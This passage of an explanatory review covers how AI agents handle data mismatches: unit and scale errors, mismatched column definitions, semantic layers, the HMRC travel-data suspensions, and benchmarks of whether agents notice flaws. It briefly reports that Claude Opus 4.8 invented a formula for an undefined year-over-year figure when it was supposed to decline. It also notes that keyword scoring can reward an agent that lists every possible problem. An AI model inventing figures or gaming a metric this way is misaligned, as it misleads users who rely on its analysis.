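Di Zio and colleagues applied the method to 2,041 Italian municipalities, which had to report in thousands of cubic metres how much water they supplied and how much they invoiced. Some reported in cubic metres or litres:

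| Figures in the wrong unit | Municipalities |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,800 |
| Invoiced only | 16 |
| Supplied only | 10 |
| Both | 215 |

Dividing water invoiced by water supplied would reveal only 26 of the 241 municipalities with errors, because the error cancels when both figures are wrong by the same factor. The researchers found the rest from water per inhabitant.

The method flagged 73 municipalities for review. Of the other 1,968, it correctly classified all 1,911 that had either no error or only the unit error. But it misclassified 12 others as errors by a factor of 1,000, apparently because the real factor was 100 or 10,000, which the model didn't include. The method can also fail when correct data have several clusters. If the shop had a few wholesale customers whose orders were 100 times the usual size, the method might wrongly divide those amounts by 100.

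Checking for powers of ten catches only some unit errors. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) defines a unit error as a change of dimension and a scale error as at least a tenfold difference within the same dimension. The orbiter's factor of 4.45 fits neither definition. An agent should also compare ratios with other common conversion factors, such as 3.28 for feet and metres, and with the exchange rate on the relevant date.

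The more conversion factors an agent checks a ratio against, the more likely it is to find a match by chance. *KohakuRAG* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from documents, counts a wrong answer as a unit error if its ratio to the right one is within 5% of a power of ten, as when the answer is 5,439 litres instead of 5,439,000. If ratios were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 4% would pass this test by chance. Adding nine more factors whose ranges don't overlap would raise that to over 40%. The agent should check that the same ratio appears in many rows before it corrects anything.

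### How language models handle units

Some language models compare quantities without first converting them to a common unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, where the first quantity has the larger number but the second has the larger unit. The models did well when the quantities were far apart, but much worse when the quantities were close.

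When the model Qwen3-4B-Base compared nearly equal metric lengths, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. The experiment tested only short answers and didn't include reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An agent that converts both lengths in code doesn't need these cues, but it still has to identify the units correctly.

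In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave models word problems in two versions, such as one with lengths in metres and one with the same lengths in centimetres. Both versions required the answer in the original unit. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% correct to 69.9% when the units changed. Of its 301 remaining errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres, it correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters", which a check of the answer's format would accept.

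Other models did much better on the converted problems. The Qwen3.5 models scored between 99.7% and 99.9%, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 97.1%. Answer length may explain part of the difference. Mistral Small 4 typically used 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 53 for GPT-OSS-20B and at least 168 for the Qwen models. Mistral Small 4's errors were concentrated in two of the four types of problem.

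Atta-Duncan also tested whether conflicting answers to differently written versions of a problem could warn of an error. The models made few errors on these problems, and 121 of the 122 warnings were false alarms.

An agent may also have to continue work that someone else has begun in another unit. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partly completed solutions to school mathematics problems. In one set of 100 problems, they changed the unit of an intermediate result without making it wrong, for example by replacing 240 minutes with 14,400 seconds. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on average, but the models differed widely:

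| Model | Original solution | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% |

Only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini were statistically significant, and all these models are older than today's leading ones. Many of the questions also didn't specify a unit for the answer. If a question asks only how long something takes, 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes, but the test marked it wrong.

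### A conversion applied twice or not at all

An agent that knows the right conversion can still apply it the wrong number of times. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system built to collect experimental limits on how strongly dark matter could interact with ordinary matter. Physicists publish these limits as curves, but some plot the interaction strength, g, and others plot g² or another related quantity.

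In an early version, both the language model that read the curve and a separate program could convert it. For one paper that plotted g², the square root could therefore be taken twice or not at all. Skipping the square root when g is 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁻¹⁶, which is 100 million times too small. Yuan and Ramanathan report errors of about eight orders of magnitude from such mistakes, although the model had read the curve correctly.

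Unit types would not have helped, because g and g² are both plain numbers here. Looking for a constant factor would also have failed, because taking a square root halves the logarithm instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. The size of the error therefore varies along the curve.

Yuan and Ramanathan told the model to return the values exactly as plotted and to name the quantity. A program then converted them once, using a reviewed list of formulas. The result for the same paper came within about 10% of the reference curve.

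The model still sometimes converted the values and labelled them as g², so the researchers added a test of their size. In the range they were studying, values of g² are far smaller than values of g. If values labelled g² are too large, the program now leaves them unchanged. In one case this kept a curve within about 15% of the reference and avoided an error of six orders of magnitude. But such tests can also cause errors, because a program might treat a genuine g² curve as g in the wrong unit and rescale it. The system therefore turns off automatic unit correction when it has flagged the quantity for human review.

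The researchers later replaced this fixed procedure with an agent that reads each paper, chooses the conversion, runs it in code and can check the result against figures in the text. When both systems used Claude Fable 5, the agent's curves met the accuracy and coverage targets in 52.6% of comparisons, against 20.9% for the fixed procedure. The systems differed in many ways, so the gap isn't due to conversions alone. For one paper, however, the fixed procedure produced the right equation but left the values unconverted, while the agent applied the equation.

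## Columns that share a name but not a definition

Two columns can use the same unit and still count different things. Suppose the shop's billing and marketing tables both have a column called "active customer". Billing counts the 2,000 people who have paid for an order in the past year. Marketing also counts anyone who has opened its newsletter, for a total of 2,950. With yearly revenue of £118,000, revenue per active customer is £59 by the first definition and £40 by the second. If an agent is allowed to buy more advertising only when this figure is above £50, it can do so using the billing table but not the marketing table.

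*Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (Qiu, 2026) describes the same problem at US broadband companies. The finance and network operations teams may both report an "active subscriber count" but define it differently. A usable definition must specify whether trial, pending and suspended accounts count. Qiu writes from experience in three regulated companies and reports no experiments.

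Columns with different names can also share a definition. "Sales" in the till system and "turnover" in the accounts may be the same money. An agent that overlooks this may report that a figure is unavailable, or add the two columns and count the revenue twice.

### How schema matching works

Schema matching means finding the columns in two sources that describe the same thing. Converting the values, for example from marks out of 100 to letter grades, is a separate step known as mapping. A matching program can draw on four kinds of evidence:

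1. Names: "cust_no" and "customer_no" share most of their letters. To connect "client" with "customer", the program needs a dictionary or a language model.
2. Values: the program compares data types, ranges, patterns and the share of values that occur in both columns. A column called "contact" that contains only eleven-digit numbers probably holds phone numbers.
3. Structure: a column next to "street" and "postcode" is more likely to be a town than a surname, and a column with many repeated values is unlikely to match a key.
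4. Documentation: the program looks for written descriptions and for matches that people have approved before. It has to reuse old matches with care. A payroll system may treat salary and income as the same thing, but a tax return can't, because income also includes rent and interest.

The program combines the evidence into a score for each pair of columns and proposes the pairs with the highest scores.

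Column names alone are often not enough to tell columns apart. In *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models*, Monka, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) tested ten ambiguous cases in which only the distribution of values distinguished the columns. A method based on names solved three, and a rule based on the values solved eight.

### Similar columns with different definitions

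A high score is good evidence that two columns are related but weak evidence that their definitions agree, because columns on the same subject usually have similar names, types and ranges even when their definitions differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of column pairs with the same definition get a high score, as do 90% of pairs that cover the same subject under different definitions and 1% of unrelated pairs. In the Fellegi–Sunter model, a high score then adds log₂(0.95/0.01) = 6.6 points in favour of "same definition" over "unrelated", but only log₂(0.95/0.90) = 0.08 points in favour of "same definition" over "same subject, different definition".

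Comparing the values more closely may not help. If one column of order amounts includes a 20% sales tax and the other doesn't, every value in the first is 1.2 times the corresponding value in the second, so the two columns are perfectly correlated.

The records on which the columns disagree are more informative. The shop's agent can list the customers whom marketing counts as active and billing doesn't. If all of them have opened a newsletter and none has paid for an order in the past year, the agent has probably found the difference. This test works only if customers are correctly linked between the two sources, and it can't reveal a difference that hasn't yet affected anyone. If no account is currently suspended, for example, the columns will agree even if only one definition includes suspended accounts.

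### Ruling out impossible matches first

Monka and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch propose filtering candidate matches with hard rules before ranking them by similarity. A correct match must, for example, have the same engine size after conversion to litres. A language model then selects one match or none from a shortlist, and their program discards any answer that isn't on the shortlist.

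One example from their tests is a car listed as "Astra 2.0", with engine code B4D and generation Mk3:

| Candidate | Generation | Text similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opel Astra Hatchback (B4D) | Mk3 | 0.34 | Correct match |
| Astra 2.0 (EP6) | Mk3 | 0.75 | Ruled out by engine code |
| Astra 2.0 (G4F) | Mk3 | 0.75 | Ruled out by engine code |
| Astra 2.0 (B4D) | 141 | 0.75 | Ruled out by generation |

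The researchers built a test with 120 records to match against about 12,000 candidates, and designed it so that the most similar candidate was usually wrong. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of correct matches that the system proposes. A perfect score is 1. Giving the language model the converted values without enforcing the rules produced an F1 of 0.08. Enforcing the rules raised it to 0.66.

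A larger model didn't make up for the lack of rules. Without the rules, only about 10% of GPT-5.4's proposed matches satisfied them at each of three model sizes.

On real data from seven car makes, the method's F1 averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.86. It does worst when the identifying code is missing or refers to something else in the other catalogue. Rules can also be too strict. In a public test of column matching, requiring the same data type ruled out some correct matches, because one source may store as text what another stores as a number.

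For "active customer", a hard rule could require both definitions to cover the same period and treat suspended accounts the same way. A program can apply that rule only if both sources record the period and how they treat suspended accounts.

### When a missing record counts as evidence

A table's definition includes which events it covers. A customer with no rows in the shop's orders table has bought nothing if the table contains every order, but may shop in the store every week if it contains only online orders.

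Qiu gives the example of a broadband company that activates a customer's connection but never sends a bill, because an update has changed the format of the identifiers that link the activation and billing systems. In the billing data, this customer looks like someone without a connection. Qiu recommends checking that each activation has a bill within one billing cycle and listing any without one for investigation.

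Even small gaps in coverage matter when the event being measured is rare. Suppose 1,000 families fly abroad, 20 emigrate, and the data lack a return flight for 3% of the 980 who come back. About 49 families then have no recorded return, although about 29 of them did come back.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, made this kind of error while looking for people who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. HMRC pays the benefit, and claimants generally must live in the UK. It asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against airline data and identify those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

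The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, explains what the data left out. Airlines send passenger details before a flight, so the records include people who never boarded. The UK doesn't collect border data on people leaving, and the system that the Home Office used for sharing data had no records of people entering. The matching also covered only flights. As a result, very different journeys could look the same:

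| What the family did | What the flight data contained |
|---|---|
| Moved abroad | Departure, no return |
| Cancelled the trip at the last minute | Departure, no return |
| Flew out and came back by ferry or train | Departure, no return |
| Flew from Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland by land | Departure, no return |

The Detail's news report *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but couldn't go because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them two years later.

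HMRC knew the travel data couldn't establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for continuing UK employment and removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible. It considered this a good result because its other child benefit checks found fraud or error in about 50% of cases.

Two changes made the full rollout less accurate. HMRC dropped the initial payroll check because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. The period covered by the travel data also grew from 12 months to five years, which nobody had planned. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the supposed absence.

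By October 2025, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Confirmed as eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by a later payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Not yet decided | 628 | 3% |

HMRC therefore restored payments to 59% of the people it had suspended. Some of them may not have been eligible, because the later payroll check was less thorough than the one in the pilot and HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone. Even if HMRC had run the payroll check before suspending anyone, 8,829 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments for a time.

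HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments. Human review did little to prevent the errors because HMRC suspended payments before asking claimants for evidence.

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It restarted the scheme in March 2026 with sea and rail data and an initial payroll check, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything.

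### What a semantic layer contains

A semantic layer gives an agent approved definitions, so that it doesn't have to guess them from column names. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, list five kinds of content. For the shop, they might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Which table to use | Take revenue from the orders table, not the marketing table |
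| Formulas | An active customer has paid for at least one order in the past 365 days |
| Joins and hierarchies | Join orders to customers on customer_no; towns belong to regions |
| Conventions in the data | Customer number 0 means a buyer without an account |
| Ambiguous words | "Sales" excludes tax unless the user asks for it |

A semantic layer can be a document that the agent reads with the question, or software that builds queries from approved definitions and returns an error if someone asks for a figure without one. The software enforces definitions that an agent might ignore or misapply if it only read them in a document.

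Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, describes a system that lets a language model write its own queries but checks them against the layer. It works in five steps:

1. The model identifies the figure, breakdown and period that the user wants.
2. The system supplies the approved definitions, joins and filters, along with the limits on what this user may see.
3. The model writes a query, asks for clarification or declines.
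4. A program checks the query before the database runs it. If the query breaks a rule, the model gets a list of the problems and can revise it up to three times.
5. The user receives the answer with the query and the definitions behind it.

GROUND includes a definition for the number of repair orders at a car dealer. The underlying table has a row for each line of an order, so the approved formula counts distinct order numbers. The definition also requires filters that keep only certain orders, such as closed orders from retail customers.

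### Three models with and without written definitions

Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured the effect of a semantic layer written as a document. They asked three models 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables, and later excluded one question because its reference query needed too much memory. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the layout of the tables and once with the document as well, which was about 9,000 characters long. The models had one attempt at each answer and couldn't run queries to explore the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models, also graded all the answers by comparing their results with those of the reference query.

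| Model | Without the document | With the document | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document made much more difference than the choice of model. Without it, models often added up daily stock levels across dates, which made the result about 1,000 times too large. They also calculated "last quarter" from today's date, but the data end in 2009, so they got empty results.

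The experiment used a single database, and all three models are older than today's leading ones. Both researchers work for Cube, a company that makes semantic-layer software. The analyst who wrote the document knew the database but hadn't seen the final version of the questions. Someone who knew the data less well might have written a less useful document.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to agents that can explore a database. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention, but don't report in detail, an internal experiment in which an agent with tools and equivalent knowledge did no better than the models that saw only the table layout. They suggest that supplying all the definitions at once works better than making an agent search for them.

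### GROUND's results

Pillai tested GROUND on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data, 82 of which required a query. The model was Claude Opus 4.8 throughout, and only the information and checks differed:

| What the model received | Wrong formula | Wrong join | Wrong grain | Missing filter | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table layout | 1% | 12% | 15% | 78% | 0% |
| Selected table descriptions | 1% | 7% | 15% | 53% | 0% |
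| Approved definitions | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GROUND: definitions, joins, access limits and checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The definitions alone eliminated the grain errors, because the approved formula already counted distinct orders. Missing filters were far more common than wrong formulas. A model can work out how to add up revenue from the table layout, but the layout doesn't show that the company excludes warranty work. Much of the gap between 50% and 95% probably comes from access limits, which only GROUND received. For example, a regional manager's total should cover only that manager's region.

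GROUND's error rates were zero partly because the program that checked its queries used the same tests as the program that scored them. Pillai also generated most of the reference answers from the semantic layer. To address this, Pillai ran a second test on 271,718 real vehicle safety complaints, with 40 reference queries written by hand. GROUND got all the values right. The model with only approved definitions scored 68%, barely more than the 65% it scored with the table layout.

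GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the simplest system. Its longer prompt may also have overloaded a weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B. On deliberately difficult questions, that model got 25% of the values right with GROUND and an average of 32% with the two systems that had no approved definitions.

### Missing and outdated definitions

A semantic layer covers only what someone has defined. In Rumiantsau and Fokeev's benchmark, many of the remaining errors involved calculations that the document didn't describe, such as percentiles and rankings based on thresholds. GROUND is supposed to decline when a figure has no approved definition, but whether it does depends on the model's judgment. When Pillai asked for a year-over-year change, which the layer didn't define, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs.

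A layer can also impose one definition where a company needs two. Finance may need to know how many subscribers are paying, while network operations needs to know how many are connected. If the layer has a single formula for "active subscribers", one team will get the wrong figure. Giving the two counts different names solves this.

Definitions also go out of date. Rumiantsau and Fokeev's document fixed the current date at 31 December 2009, which is right for a database that ends on that day. If a company added 2010 sales without updating the document, a question about last quarter would still return figures from 2009. A system that enforces its definitions might even reject a query with the correct dates.

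Software can detect some of these changes. If the shop's definition of an active customer mentions the account statuses "open" and "closed", a program can flag "paused" when it first appears. But it can't detect when an existing value changes meaning. For example, when the Home Office's matches began to cover five years instead of one, each match still meant that someone appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The supplier has to tell its users about changes like this, or someone has to review the definitions regularly.

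### Qualifiers lost between a database and an agent

Even when a database's columns are carefully defined, an agent may not receive the definitions. It usually reaches the database through an API (an interface for programs) and a wrapper (code that turns the API into a tool for the agent). Either one can drop a qualifier, such as the species a measurement comes from, and still return a valid response.

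In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. A language model compared the tools' documentation, websites, APIs and wrappers to find possible faults. They then had an agent use the tools on concrete tasks, and manually checked 198 test cases from 15 databases and similar resources. They confirmed 91 silent failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The agent's own misreadings were less common.

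These counts don't show how often ToolUniverse fails in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately tested suspected faults. They do show what kinds of information can disappear:

| Qualifier | Full information | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Species | The BiGG Models website names the organism for a metabolic model | An empty organism field |
| Evidence type | CIViC, a cancer database, separates single pieces of evidence from conclusions based on several | Results that blur the distinction |
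| Unit | Expression Atlas reports gene activity in one of two units | A number without a unit |
| Search scope | EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 records | At most 1,000 records per search |

Sometimes a database has already grouped different things under one name. ChIP-Atlas, which collects data on how proteins interact with DNA, files phospho-SMAD3, a chemically modified form of SMAD3, under SMAD3. An agent that joins this data to another source by protein name may therefore combine measurements of different forms of the protein.

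A missing qualifier can also make an empty result ambiguous. ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, shows a notice on its website when a trial has posted no results. For such a trial, the agent's tool reports success and returns an empty list of outcomes without the notice. An agent could conclude that the trial found nothing.

Singh and colleagues recommend that APIs and wrappers list their limits in a form that software can read, and that developers test whether each step preserves qualifiers. Until tools provide this, an agent can compare the number of records it received with the total number of matches, if the database reports one. It can also look up a few records on the database's website to see which fields are missing from its copy.

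## Whether agents notice a mismatch that nobody points out

Suppose a shop's sales figures include tax for York but not for Leeds, and the shop asks an agent to compare the two towns. If the request mentions the tax, the agent only has to remove it. Otherwise, the agent first has to notice the difference. A test that mentions the mismatch in its instructions therefore measures only whether the agent can correct it. Leaving it out also tests whether the agent notices it.

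A single accuracy score mixes the two abilities. If an agent can't get the right answer without noticing the flaw, its accuracy is d × e, where d is the chance that it notices and e is the chance that it then makes the right correction. Two invented agents can have the same score for opposite reasons:

| Agent | Notices (d) | Corrects after noticing (e) | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a hint |
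|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 45% | 90% |

Agent B would improve greatly if its owner listed the known flaws in the data. Agent A would improve little, because it already notices most flaws but often corrects them wrongly.

### How DiscRun-Bench separates discovery from execution

Chen and Arifuzzaman built DiscRun-Bench to measure the two abilities separately. The benchmark has 33 task versions in ten families, which cover data preparation on subjects such as river flows, climate, business loans and online sales. Each family has one version without a hint and two or three others, nearly all with hints. All versions in a family use the same data and contain the same hazards. In some families, each hinted version names exactly one hazard. In others, the versions differ in how strongly they hint and in whether the agent should stop at a bad record or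 skip and report it.

In eight of the ten families, one hazard is that the output covers only part of what the task requires. Other hazards include unconverted units, two sources that disagree, and information from after the decision date.

The agent can receive three levels of help:

1. A generic request to clean and prepare the data, with only the raw files.
2. A specific task, again with only the raw files.
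3. The same specific task, with notes on the dataset, format specifications and lists of codes.

A program compares the agent's data with reference values and searches its written answer for keywords that indicate a caveat. The agent passes if the data are correct and it mentions the required hazards. If only one of these is true, the result counts as partial.

### Results by model

Chen and Arifuzzaman tested four models, all older than today's leading ones. The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed, based on one run per task:

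| Model | Specific task, no hint (10 tasks) | With a hint (23 tasks) | With a hint and documentation (23 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The versions of a task can require different caveats, so the first two columns don't show that hints were useless to Sonnet. Chen and Arifuzzaman report a more direct measure for Haiku, the share of hazards it mentioned over three runs per task. Haiku mentioned 57% of the hazards when the instructions named none, and 76% of those that the instructions did name. It therefore had trouble finding hazards on its own, but it also left out about a quarter of those it had been told about. A planning-and-checking procedure raised both rates, which suggests that Haiku could recognize many of the hazards it had left out.

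Hints also narrow down how to do the work, which can help an agent even if it would have noticed the mismatch on its own. On a task about business loans, Sonnet got a partial result in 19 steps without a hint, and passed two versions of the task in 11 and 16 steps with hints. The gap between hinted and unhinted results can therefore overstate how much an agent fails to notice.

The two weaker models failed too early to show much about whether agents notice mismatches. Flash-Lite stopped after an average of 2.7 steps, usually without valid output, and GPT-4o-mini often approached the limit of 30 steps without finishing. Even Haiku lost some acceptable answers because, in 22 of 147 runs, it wrapped its answer in an extra layer of code that the scoring program rejected.

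### Units noticed, mismatched documentation missed

The results for Sonnet and Haiku depended heavily on the kind of hazard:

| Hazard | Sonnet 4.6 failed to mention it | Haiku 4.5 failed to mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Values need a unit conversion | 0 of 19 runs | 1 of 19 runs |
| The documentation describes a different format from the file's | 18 of 19 runs | 18 of 18 runs |

The difference is large, but each row comes mainly from one family of tasks. The unit hazard is in the climate data, which include GHCN-Daily, a widely used archive that stores temperatures in tenths of a degree Celsius. Both models may have learned this convention in training, so they might do worse with a private company's undocumented units.

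The documentation mismatch is in the river data. An agent that overlooks it can still produce correct values if it reads the file as it is and ignores the description. The risk comes later, when another person or program relies on the description. The failure rate may also overstate the weakness, since in many runs the agent received the raw files without the separate documentation folder.

Keyword scoring adds further uncertainty because the program can miss a caveat phrased in unexpected words, or credit one that the agent copied without understanding. On a food inspection task, GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation but didn't follow the documented policy in its code. The rates also measure only how many real hazards an agent mentions, so an agent could score well by listing every problem it can think of.

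### Why more documentation can hurt

Sonnet's pass rate on hinted tasks fell from 70% to 57% when it had the documentation, a difference of three tasks out of 23, even though documentation can contain the facts that a table leaves out, such as its units and period.

One cause was the limit on steps. Sonnet merged World Bank figures with another source successfully without the documentation, but when it had the documentation, it spent more steps exploring and reached the limit before submitting a valid answer. The food-inspection task went from a fail to a pass with documentation, but the earlier failure was partly due to the formatting slip described above. With one run per task, small changes like these could also be due to chance.

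How information is presented may matter more than how much there is. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31.0% of questions about government data correctly when it saw the first ten rows of each table. Adding a description of the columns and up to 200 rows lowered accuracy to 27.5%. Accuracy was 36.0% with a compact summary of each column, which lists the distinct values if the column contains categories.

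### Planted errors in single tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from Google, tests whether models can calculate correctly from flawed tables. Experts started with clean tables and wrote programs that added errors to at most 10% of the rows. Each program produced a flawed table and a properly corrected one. The model is given the flawed table, but the right answer is calculated from the corrected one. Using the flawed table as it stands always gives a wrong answer or none.

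The benchmark has 53 tasks and five kinds of error. By varying the size of the tables, the researchers turned these into 2,980 test cases. They tested the following models on a smaller set of 313, with tools for running code:

| Table | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Missing values | 37.7% | 73.6% | 50.9% |
| Invalid values, such as a fare of −1 | 41.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
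| Implausible extremes | 60.4% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Inconsistent formats or units | 73.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Contradictions between cells | 30.4% | 44.6% | 41.1% |

Inconsistent formats and units were again among the easier flaws to notice. Contradictions, such as a trip that ends before it starts, were harder because each value can look normal on its own. Many mismatches between sources also involve values that look normal separately. For example, a quarterly total and a yearly total may both seem plausible until someone compares them.

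However, RADAR isn't purely a test of whether models notice errors on their own, because Gu and colleagues told every model which five kinds of error to look for, but not where they were. They also found that models using code could apply a general routine, such as dropping rows with missing data, without identifying the specific error.

### Finding an error and knowing what to do with it

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, used 154 of the RADAR cases to find out which step causes the wrong answers. Models answered each question from the original flawed table, from a copy with the relevant errors marked, and from a copy that people had already repaired. With tools for running code, they got these scores:

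| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors helped by 8 to 11 percentage points, though these gains were statistically uncertain. Repairing the errors added another 39 to 59 points. A mark shows that a body mass index is wrong, but the model still has to recalculate it from height and weight, or drop the row if either is missing.

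GPT-5 Mini's results would correspond to noticing about 81% of the flaws (d = 47.4 / 58.4) and correctly handling 58% of those it noticed (e). This estimate is rough because a model can sometimes get the right answer without noticing a flaw. Still, it suggests that these models had more trouble handling these errors than noticing them.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to list suspicious rows, and the results depended on where the rows were in the table. When GPT-5 Mini read the table directly, it found every relevant error in 43.9% of trials with the faulty rows near the top and 60.6% with the same rows near the end. When it used code, the difference shrank to 3.3 points, which could be chance. So a model that misses an error in one arrangement may recognize it in another.

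Qwen Plus found all the relevant errors in 58.9% of cases when it inspected a table five times in its original order, compared with 78.7% when the researchers shuffled the rows before each inspection. But it also raised many false alarms. Over five shuffled inspections, it flagged at least one row in 10 of 13 tables that had no error relevant to the question.

Newer models do well when a question tells them what sort of problem to find. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SleuthBench*, planted patterns and data-quality problems in public tables of 1,000 rows and tested six models. One question, for example, says that a yes-or-no column marks records for review and asks which column it is. The scores on data-quality questions were close together:

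| Model | Data-quality questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% |

These results don't show whether the same models would notice such a problem while working on something else. For instance, a shop owner might ask for sales by town without asking whether any column marks unreliable orders.

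### Old figures and other faults without an error message

*AgentCheck*, the source of the experiment with India's 2011 census, also compares silent faults with other kinds. Its silent faults are tool responses that are out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but carry no error code. The other kinds include faults an agent can see immediately, such as denied permission.

| Agent | Silent faults handled correctly | Other tests handled correctly |
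|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the best overall | 29 of 40 (73%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Llama, the worst overall | 13 of 40 (33%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

All five agents did worst on silent faults. In the census test, the response included the year, and two agents read it and found the latest population figure. The others had the same metadata but didn't check it against the word "current" in the question.

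### Totals listed beside their parts

Government tables often list a total alongside the figures that make it up. A table of the shop's sales could have rows for Leeds (65), York (60) and "All towns" (125). Adding up the column gives 250, twice the true total. The categories overlap, which breaks the disjointness condition for a valid sum, even though no join has repeated any rows.

Hasegawa and colleagues found this error in their benchmark of 178 government datasets, some with millions of rows, several tables or separate data dictionaries. They asked 211 sets of questions, over half of which had several parts. The questions didn't warn about flaws. Even with an agent that could revise its code, no model got more than 40% of the sets completely right:

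| Model | All parts of a set correct | Individual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.8% | 48.9% |

The researchers then sorted the errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash by cause. The largest group, at 32.4%, was failures to apply a condition that the question left implicit. In a common example, the model counted everyone twice in a population table with rows for "male", "female" and "total". The agent's summary of a table lists the values in each column of categories, so the word "total" would normally have been visible to it.

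In another 4.3% of errors, the model chose the wrong table. Some datasets have a separate table for each year and give the year only in the metadata, so the model could answer a question about one year with another year's figures. Misreading a data dictionary or similar material caused 3.9% of errors.

These percentages are shares of one model's errors, and the largest group includes other missing conditions besides double-counted totals. The percentages don't show how often an agent would make such a mistake when a table contains a total or doesn't make its year obvious. The wrong-table errors may be rare because few questions gave the model a chance to make them.

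### Choosing the right tables is not enough

*Data Analysis in the Wild* tests agents on files. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* tests whether they can combine databases to answer 104 questions about 17 datasets. Given full descriptions and hints, GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly on the first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%.

The researchers used GPT-5 to classify 196 failed attempts. Among those that produced a wrong answer, 57% had faulty execution, 31% had a faulty plan and 11% used the wrong data. The boundary between planning and execution is uncertain, since GPT-5.4 classified the same attempts as 44% execution and 42% planning. In both classifications, choosing the wrong data was much less common than either.

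This doesn't mean the agents noticed most mismatches. For example, a faulty plan might average the books' average ratings when the question requires an average of all the individual reviews. The agent has chosen the right table but overlooked its level of detail. A benchmark that classifies errors by stage of work can therefore record a missed mismatch as bad planning or bad code.

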